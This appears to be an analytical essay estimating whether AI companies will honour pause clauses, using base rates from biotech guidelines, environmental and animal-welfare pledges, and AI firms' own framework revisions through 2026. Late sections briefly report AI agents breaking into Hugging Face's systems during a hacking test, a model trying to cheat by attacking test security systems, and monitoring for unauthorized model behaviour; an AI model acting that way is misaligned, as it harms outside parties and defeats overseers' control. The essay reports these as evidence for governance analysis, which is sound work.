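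Companies did enter the field in time to work under the NIH guidelines, though the guidelines didn't bind them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), written for Congress, found "no evidence of industrial noncompliance". Two threats encouraged compliance. A court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care if an engineered organism hurt somebody, and Congress might legislate if companies ignored them. Complying was also easier because the rules for large-scale production were close to what drug companies already did to keep their products pure.

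NIH was badly placed to notice violations, and there were no penalties for them. A company's own biosafety committee decided whether its factory met the standard, and outside visits were only for gathering information. Patricia King, a lawyer on NIH's advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the advisory committee seemed to be approving projects it had no authority to control.

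Companies also found legitimate ways to avoid the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Genentech avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial gene, which it used to produce insulin in 1978. The guidelines treated artificial genes as less dangerous because they brought no unknown animal or viral DNA with them. This could count as a success for the guidelines, since they pushed a company toward a safer method. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that the threat of a pause would work the same way. But an AI company could also redesign a model to stay technically below a threshold without making it safer.

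Others moved their work to avoid local rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, recounts how Walter Gilbert of Harvard, a founder of Biogen, took gene-cloning experiments to a British military laboratory because he feared that local rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would delay them. The Berkeley company Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

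Biogen later chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, despite the strict rules, because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and because the political fight there was over. It agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit because the city could then have shut down a plant on which it had spent millions. Biogen accepted conditions on how it worked but objected to a continuing risk of being made to stop, which a pause clause also creates.

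The best evidence of commercial restraint comes from a lesser-known case, hepatitis B research. NIH's guidelines at first prohibited cloning the virus, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that two European groups got a head start of about a year as a result, which it counts as a possible disadvantage for American companies. If American companies did hold back, they accepted a delay under rules that didn't bind them, while competitors abroad went ahead. But this was a single line of research, and NIH later relaxed the rules.

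The Office of Technology Assessment also worried about companies that had not yet entered the field. These companies wouldn't remember when legislation had seemed inevitable, and they might take shortcuts to catch up. AI has the same problem if a new developer doesn't feel bound by promises its older competitors made in 2023 and 2024.

Heritable editing may soon offer a better test of what happens to a moratorium when investors fund work in the field. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

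### Competition for careers

People who favor the biological comparison can reply that scientists had a lot to lose even without revenue at stake. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) compares the ambitious young biologists of the time to investment bankers and thinks they worried more about keeping a competitive edge than about infection. They needed results to get grants and permanent jobs. When Cambridge's rules barred Baltimore from experiments that NIH allowed, he wrote to MIT's provost, "We need to be cloning now."

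This pressure led to violations. In early 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher had mistaken its status, but that the laboratory kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the mistake, then destroyed them. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory around that time thought it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the younger researchers. By 1981 there were three known violations of the guidelines. None involved a company or endangered anybody.

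The biologists made a sacrifice by holding back, and three known violations in about five years is a good record for such a competitive field. But scientists compete for the approval of other scientists, who can withhold it from someone who breaks the rules. A researcher who had ignored the 1974 moratorium would have got results first but perhaps lost the recognition for them. AI companies compete for customers, most of whom won't refuse a better model because its developer skipped a pause.

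The 1974 moratorium also applied to everyone at once, so nobody who followed it fell behind. A pause clause usually commits only one company, so its closest precedent in biology is Berg's 1971 decision to stop work in his own laboratory. Berg kept to it, and another laboratory cloned genes first. The race slowed only when he persuaded his competitors to sign the letter too.

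## The case for counting pledges across many industries

Peach Bottom, LIBOR and the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium are well known partly because they were unusual. Most corporate promises get a press release and then very little attention, whether or not the company keeps them. A forecaster who reasons from famous cases doesn't know how many similar pledges were kept or broken with little notice. The forecaster can instead use a broad class in which the total number of pledges is known, by listing the pledges first and then checking how each one turned out.

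Corporate climate targets show how misleading well-publicized cases can be. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It found news coverage of the outcome for 48 companies that met their targets and only three that missed them. A count based on that coverage would give a success rate of 94%, but only 61% of the 1,041 companies reported meeting their targets. In finance, the famous cases are failures, so a count based on them would probably understate the success rate.

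A broad class also gives more precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval around the 61% runs from about 58% to 64%, while the interval for the three failed schemes in finance runs from zero to about 71%.

### Voluntary schemes of every kind

The broadest count is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), which McCarthy and Morling wrote for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. They searched the web for voluntary schemes in any industry and found enough information to score 161 of them. About two-thirds dealt with environmental problems such as waste and energy use, and the rest with matters such as advertising and safety.

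They scored each scheme on up to three questions: whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how much of the industry took part. A scheme scored low on meeting targets if it met at most half of them or if at most half of its firms complied. Of the schemes they could score on this question, 64% scored low, 13% medium and 23% high, so about 36% met most of their targets. On ambition, 78% scored low, meaning that their targets were little more than business as usual or fell well short of what the policy goal required.

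Schemes did better with a legal backstop or other government support. Among those that operated alongside regulation or tax incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% had no low scores on the questions McCarthy and Morling could assess, compared with 8% of the others. But McCarthy and Morling had information about such support for only 39% of the schemes, and they call this result indicative.

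The RSPB favors environmental regulation, so it had an interest in finding that voluntary schemes fail, but it published its scoring rules and list of schemes. McCarthy and Morling had to rely on industry self-reporting for some schemes, which would tend to make those schemes look better. They also left out initiatives that individual firms pursued on their own, which is a bigger problem for forecasting AI commitments because most safety frameworks are of that kind.

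### Did joining make a difference?

A scheme can meet all its targets and still fail the effect test. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies that compared participants in American voluntary environmental programs with other firms. The studies covered more than 30,000 firms, and the non-participants did 7.7% better, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). McCarthy and Morling summarize the same analysis more cautiously, as showing no significant improvement among participants compared with non-participants. Under either summary, the result resembles what King and Lenox found for Responsible Care.

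*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviewed this research and proposed judging a program's effect by how many firms join and how much each one changes. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) applied this framework to later evidence and found that both numbers are usually small. Performance Track, the US Environmental Protection Agency's flagship program, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have joined. Programs with bigger rewards tend to have stricter entry requirements, which few firms want to meet.

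The agency's 33/50 program shows how hard it is to measure the change in each firm. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Researchers first credited the program with a cut of about 28% in three years, but others then found that firms had made most of the reductions before it started. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when another researcher excluded two chemicals that an international treaty required firms to phase out anyway.

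Programs vary widely around these averages. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs and found that the rigor of a program's internal rules determined whether it improved its participants' environmental performance. A forecaster who knows how strict a program's rules are can therefore make a better prediction than one who uses the average for all programs.

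### Promises that disappear

A company can also simply stop mentioning a promise. The Finnish airline Finnair had an emissions target for 2020, but when the year came, it didn't mention the target in its financial statements. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

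Jiang and colleagues found many cases like this in data from CDP, an organization that collects companies' environmental disclosures. They looked at targets that covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or its purchased energy. They counted a target as achieved if the company reported reaching it, as failed if the company's final report showed a shortfall, and as disappeared if the company stopped mentioning the unmet target before the final report was due. By these definitions, 633 companies achieved their targets, 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared.

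The success rate depends heavily on how one treats the 320:

| Treatment of vanished targets | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 633 ÷ 1,041 | 60.8% |
| Leave them out | 633 ÷ (633 + 88) | 87.8% |
| Estimate how many the companies would have met | (633 + 118) ÷ 1,041 | 72.1% |

The last row uses a check the researchers made on some of the vanished targets. Where a target was for a company's total emissions, they could work out from the company's own figures whether it had been on course. They found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share of all 320 would have missed, about 118 would have succeeded.

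Leaving out the vanished targets is hard to defend, because companies that had fallen behind were more likely to drop theirs. Counting them all as failures is right under the wording test, but too harsh if the question is whether emissions fell, since some companies replaced an old target with a tougher one. The pandemic is a weak excuse, since only 15% of the targets that vanished did so in 2020.

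Even 61% may be too high, because the companies reported their own progress and the researchers excluded any company that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

Companies had little reason to be open about failing. Those that announced targets got better media coverage and environmental ratings, while those that missed them suffered no measurable penalty on average. The researchers found 78 sustainability reports from the companies that failed, and only 26 disclosed the failure. FedEx and Kraft Heinz admitted theirs and got critical headlines, and over the following days their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected. Two cases are too few to prove that the headlines were the cause, but other companies might well see them as a reason to keep quiet.

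An AI company could drop a promise in the same way, by publishing a new version of its framework that leaves the promise out. A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI commitments should decide how to count such omissions before looking at the results, because otherwise it's easy to choose whichever method gives the answer they expected.

### Cage-free eggs

By mid-2025, more than 2,700 companies had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, according to Bollard and Buckland (2025). The campaigners who won these promises also count them. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, publishes a yearly report, and the Chicken Watch database tracks individual pledges. Campaigners check a company's public statements, ask its suppliers, or use outside audits.

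In August 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reported that companies had met 92% of the cage-free pledges due by 2024. More than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, were due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had met only 64% of all the pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. That figure includes the older pledges, so the rate for the 2025 pledges alone must be lower. If the two groups were the same size, it would be about 35%.

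A forecaster who relied on the 92% would have been badly wrong. Companies that expected an easy transition could set early deadlines, so the first pledges to come due were probably easier to keep than the rest. AI companies' early compliance could mislead forecasters in the same way if the companies have so far had to keep only the easier parts of their frameworks.

Grocers had particular trouble. Walmart and Kroger, which made their pledges in 2016, announced that they would miss the 2025 deadline. WATTAgNet reported that cage-free eggs made up only 20% of Walmart's US egg sales in fiscal 2022. Target said in 2024 that it would miss the deadline too, and The Minnesota Star Tribune (2024) noted that retailers blamed bird flu and prices. In Canada, none of the leading grocers that campaigners assessed had kept a joint 2016 pledge, according to Retail Insider's *Canadian Retailers Falling Short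 on Cage-Free Egg Pledges* (2025).

Food manufacturers did better. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) found that most, including PepsiCo, Campbell's and Hershey's, had kept their promises. Eggs are a small part of the cost of most packaged foods, whereas grocers have to sell cage-free eggs to shoppers who can see the price. In one American study, 55% of consumers wouldn't pay extra for them. A few manufacturers dropped their pledges, and Sustainable Food Business reports that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed theirs without explanation.

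Counting companies gives a café chain as much weight as Walmart. When Betts (2025) announced the 92% figure online, a reader suggested counting hens instead, because that figure would overstate progress if the biggest buyers were falling behind.

The pledges do seem to have helped hens. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years that linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, after accounting for new laws.

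The same campaigners also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better housing, slower-growing breeds, more humane slaughter and outside verification. Companies had met 6% of the commitments due by the end of 2025, and 76% of the companies concerned hadn't publicly reported any progress.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

One collective pledge lasted much longer than most. In April 2006, Greenpeace traced soy from cleared Amazon land to European chicken feed, and from there to McDonald's. McDonald's and other buyers pressured their suppliers. On 24 July 2006, two Brazilian trade associations, whose members bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon, promised not to buy soy from land cleared after that date. The promise was for two years at first, but the traders kept renewing it and made it indefinite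 in 2016.

A working group of traders and environmental organizations ran the moratorium, and the Brazilian government later joined it. The group used satellite images to find soy growing on newly cleared land. Traders had to refuse that soy, and auditors checked their purchases. The rule applied only to land planted with soy, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older fields. The group later moved the cutoff date to July 2008 to match a new Brazilian forest law. This exempted two years of clearing, so on a strict reading the moratorium failed the wording test long before it broke down.

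The Amazon soy moratorium did well on the effect test. Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2015 that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium, compared with about 1% by 2014. Brazil's government was also cracking down on illegal clearing then, so the traders were not responsible for the whole decline. To separate the two influences, Robert Heilmayr and colleagues compared land that was suitable for soy with other land, inside and outside the Amazon. They estimated in *Nature Food* in 2020 that the moratorium had prevented about 18,000 square kilometers of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000.

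Farmers resented the soy moratorium because Brazilian law lets Amazon landowners clear up to a fifth of their property, and the traders rejected soy even from land cleared legally. Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, passed a law to withdraw tax breaks from companies in agreements stricter than Brazil's own environmental rules. In August 2025 officials at the national competition authority, who suspected the traders of acting as a cartel, ordered them to suspend the moratorium, but the authority then delayed the order until the end of the year. In early January 2026, days after the Mato Grosso law took effect, the association that represents the largest traders announced that it was withdrawing.

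For more than 19 years, the traders had turned away soy they could have sold, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes a pause clause can last. Almost all of them had made the same promise, so none lost much business to rivals that hadn't. Politics and antitrust law did more than competition to end the moratorium, and they also started the collapse of the bankers' climate alliance. But a count of pledges would have listed the moratorium as a success in 2024 and would list it in 2026 as a failure, or at best as a pledge that had lost its most important members.

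### Why the rates are so far apart

| Source | What it counted | Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSPB | About 147 voluntary schemes | Met more than half of its targets, or more than half of its firms complied | 36% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 | Company reported meeting its target | 61%, or 88% without vanished targets |
| Faunalytics | Cage-free pledges due by 2025 | All of the company's eggs are cage-free | 64% |
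| Faunalytics | Better Chicken Commitments due by 2025 | Company meets all five requirements | 6% |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of success. The RSPB counts a scheme that met 60% of its targets as a success, while a restaurant chain that buys 95% cage-free eggs counts as a failure. Under a common standard, the gap between the voluntary schemes and the egg pledges would be wider.

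Egg pledges are unusually easy to check, because a hen either lives in a cage or doesn't. By contrast, McCarthy and Morling found that many voluntary schemes had no clear targets. Campaigners also watch egg buyers closely and publicly name those that fall behind, whereas few people noticed when a company missed its emissions target. Jiang and colleagues found that companies met more of their targets, and dropped fewer, if they were in places with a freer press or if their emissions got more media coverage. A UK government review of self-regulation suggests that monitoring may improve results more than threats of regulation do.

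When companies report on themselves, a high success rate may just mean that they choose what to report. The US Department of Energy once ran a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions. Coglianese and Nash cite research that found participants reported reductions while their emissions were rising.

Stricter disclosure rules don't necessarily solve this. Jiang and colleagues found lower success rates in countries that required environmental disclosure, mainly because more targets disappeared there. They suggest that dropping a target may hurt a company less than publicly missing it, or that the successes companies report elsewhere are less reliable. The platforms similarly cut their disinformation commitments shortly before audits began.

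Cost does not fully explain which pledges companies keep. Faunalytics reports that cage-free housing costs American egg producers at least 8% to 19% more than cages, while the Better Chicken Commitment adds 6% to 22% to the cost of producing a chicken. Despite these similar ranges, companies have met ten times as large a share of their cage-free pledges as of their chicken pledges. The chicken commitment is newer, campaigners have given it less attention, and a company has to make several changes at once to meet it.

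Safety frameworks are a mixed case. Their thresholds are often vague and the companies mostly test their own models, but many outsiders monitor the companies, and some have already scored them against their White House pledges.

### Does a broad class mix cheap promises with costly ones?

*Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that about 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. A promise that so many large companies are willing to make may have little in common with a promise to stop training a valuable AI model. A broad reference class may contain so many easy promises that its average success rate is much too high an estimate for the hard ones.

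The chicken pledges show how large this error can be. Suppose a forecaster combined them in one class, with nine cage-free pledges for every Better Chicken Commitment. The combined success rate would be 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 6%, or about 58%. That is close to the 64% rate for cage-free pledges but almost ten times the 6% rate for Better Chicken Commitments.

The evidence from other pledges is less clear. Jiang and colleagues found that ambitious emissions targets were no more likely to fail than modest ones, and McCarthy and Morling found no significant relationship between a scheme's ambition and whether it met its targets. But ambitious targets aren't always expensive to meet. Companies in low-emission industries met about 70% of their targets, compared with 56% in high-emission industries, where cutting emissions is often harder. The gap arose mostly because a larger share of targets disappeared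 in high-emission industries.

Pause clauses also differ from these pledges in their timing. A company with an emissions target knows the deadline years ahead and can look for the cheapest way to meet the target. A pause clause has no set date and applies when a model is nearly ready but its safeguards aren't, which is when a delay hurts the company most. The Soy Moratorium is a closer match because traders had to refuse soy whenever a farmer offered some from land the agreement excluded, but it is a single, famous case.

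People who favor counting can answer that a forecaster can use different rates for different promises in a framework. Most of the promises are for routine work, such as running tests, publishing reports and improving security, and a success rate of around 60% is a reasonable starting point for those. For the pause clause, a forecaster should start much lower, perhaps closer to the Better Chicken Commitment's rate, and raise the estimate if rivals have made the same promise and outsiders can check it, as with the soy traders. This is more accurate than using one average, but the forecaster must again decide which pledges are similar, and has far fewer cases to count.

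## The AI companies' own record since 2023

The AI companies' own earlier promises are much easier to justify as a reference class for a pause clause than the promises of egg buyers or soy traders, because the same companies made them about the same kind of product while competing with the same rivals. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That seems to be this class, though three years of promises by a handful of companies may not amount to reliable statistics.

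The case for using this class got stronger in 2026. Until then, the companies had mostly written and rewritten their pause clauses without having to act on them. In August, OpenAI announced that a model in development might have reached the level at which its framework called for a halt. Forecasters could then consider a company's behavior under pressure as well as its written commitments.

### Scoring the White House commitments

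Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later, the last of them Apple. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

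Wang and colleagues report that the companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not whether they complied. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they protect model weights from theft. The 17% score for weight security may therefore be much lower than actual compliance.

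Other scores are probably too high. The companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they don't make models that produce either. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

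The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The companies had promised the White House to test, report and do research, but not to hold back a model. The 52% is therefore a rough check on the starting estimate of about 60% for routine promises, which the broader count of corporate pledges suggested, but it is of very little use for forecasting whether pause clauses will hold.

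### How the pause clauses changed

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic's. OpenAI said it would rate each model's risk, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. It made an exception for work that improved safety.

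OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical example that later proved quite close to reality. In the example, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach the critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards bring the risk back down to high, and an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards work before the model reaches the critical level.

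Anthropic's 2023 policy already had an escape clause for an extreme emergency, but Anthropic had also written that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't excuse its own. It partly reversed that position in October 2024, when it added a footnote to version 2.0 that let it lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it used this exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and argue to the US government for regulation.

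Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first framework, from May 2024, it wrote that it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its response "may" involve a pause. It added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

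Meta published its framework the same month. In it, Meta promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model wasn't unique and that it didn't need to stop. This condition works much like an exception for rivals, so Meta didn't need to add a separate one.

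OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

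OpenAI loosened other parts of the framework at the same time. In 2023 it had promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results. Under the new version, it would work with outside evaluators if they were available and it judged that a release warranted deeper testing. It also removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

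One change, however, made OpenAI's commitment stricter. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". From April 2025, it only had to do so in many well-protected critical systems, which is easier. Under both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Without the change, OpenAI could more easily have argued in 2026 that its new model wasn't critical. A wording test that counts every edit as a weakening would misclassify this one.

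Anthropic revised its policy again on 14 May 2025, narrowing the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it applied its level 3 safeguards to a model for the first time. It complied with the policy, but it had made compliance easier shortly beforehand.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a much bigger change. Beside each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists what the company plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept a weaker promise to stay in line with them if it could be confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same.

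Anthropic said it made the change partly because its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but thought such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

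Anthropic had also hoped for government help by the time its models became really dangerous, but governments had moved slowly. Some of the protections in its earlier policy might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which ranks security by the strength of the attackers it can stop. RAND considers the top level "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from the national security community.

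Anthropic's other argument was about losing the lead to less careful rivals, though it admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew the promise before a unilateral pause had harmed it, when it could see that the harm might be large. A forecaster should therefore allow for companies breaking pledges before keeping them does any harm.

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining its higher safety levels so that they would be easy to comply with. It considered this but decided that it would undermine the spirit of the policy. If it had done so, the pledge would have looked better on the wording test, but the company would have been no more likely to pause.

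By Anthropic's own account, the old policy did have some effect. It made the company develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The replacement adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and sometimes let outside experts review it. Anthropic must also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it describes these as public goals and not "hard commitments".

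The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, published a mixed assessment by Williams and Freund. If they were right that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, the new version changed the company's likely behavior less than it changed the text, and the more detailed reporting may partly make up for the change. But outsiders lost a standard they could have held the company to.

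Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some of the edits are hard to classify as weakening or strengthening it. In February, for example, the threshold for new biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a threat actor cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to be able to replace scarce human experts. The lower damage level makes the threshold easier to reach, while the requirement about experts probably makes it harder. A forecaster who wants to count how often companies weaken their frameworks has to make many judgments like this.

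### OpenAI slows down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by restricting what its models could do inside its research systems. Then, on 7 August, it announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level of hacking ability for a different model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

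Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release.

OpenAI gave more details on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its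 AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also introduced a system that monitors its models for signs of unauthorized behavior. If the system raises a serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so this expense will continue.

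On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

OpenAI supported this with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

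OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning about the model. A limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's most powerful hacking abilities.

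Later that month, OpenAI also chose not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (28 September). This is separate evidence because OpenAI had just shown that it was willing to release a model it considered Critical.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI paused the work on Astra that failed its new security rules but continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On a strict reading, continuing that training was a breach if Astra had already reached the Critical level in August.

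OpenAI can defend itself in two ways. First, the instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule that level out. Second, the instruction ends once OpenAI has specified the standard. OpenAI described the safeguards a Critical model needs in the same announcement that gave Astra the rating, so on this reading the duty to halt ended at the moment it took effect.

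The defense is reasonable, but it makes the clause much weaker than it sounds. A company that controls both the rating and the standard can write the standard before announcing the rating, so it will never have to stop completely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary published after the 2025 revision, had already pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical models.

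Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI set a more demanding condition for Critical models. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's stricter controls in August look like an attempt to meet this condition. But an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, so outsiders can't check much of the process.

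OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still only planning the update on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra. This suggests that OpenAI's models improved faster than its rules, but it doesn't count as a broken commitment because OpenAI had stated an expectation, not made a promise.

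OpenAI showed more restraint than many skeptics would have forecast. It delayed a valuable model and its largest training run, and it didn't use its exception for rivals to justify the release. But the delay was short, and it's unclear how much of it the framework caused. OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused training after the Hugging Face break-in to make its systems more secure, although it had told reporters in August that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to that incident. A company without a pause clause might also stop work for two weeks after its software attacked another firm.

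A sudden accident may therefore have helped prompt OpenAI to stop, as Bhopal and Three Mile Island helped prompt action in the chemical and nuclear industries. Before counting August 2026 as a success for pause clauses, a forecaster should ask whether OpenAI would have stopped for a bad test result alone. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on that question because it didn't come straight after a break-in.

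### Anthropic's threshold and its delay

Anthropic didn't pause that August. It said in a 186-page report that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

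Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to reach this threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further. If a normal year of better algorithms and more computing power is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at twice the rate brings two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

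The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The July 2026 version has no such rule for a company acting alone. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all its important AI development, and use AI to search those records for threats. It also plans to test its models' behavior systematically and to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its own safeguards. It must publish what it finds, and at least one independent expert must review the report.

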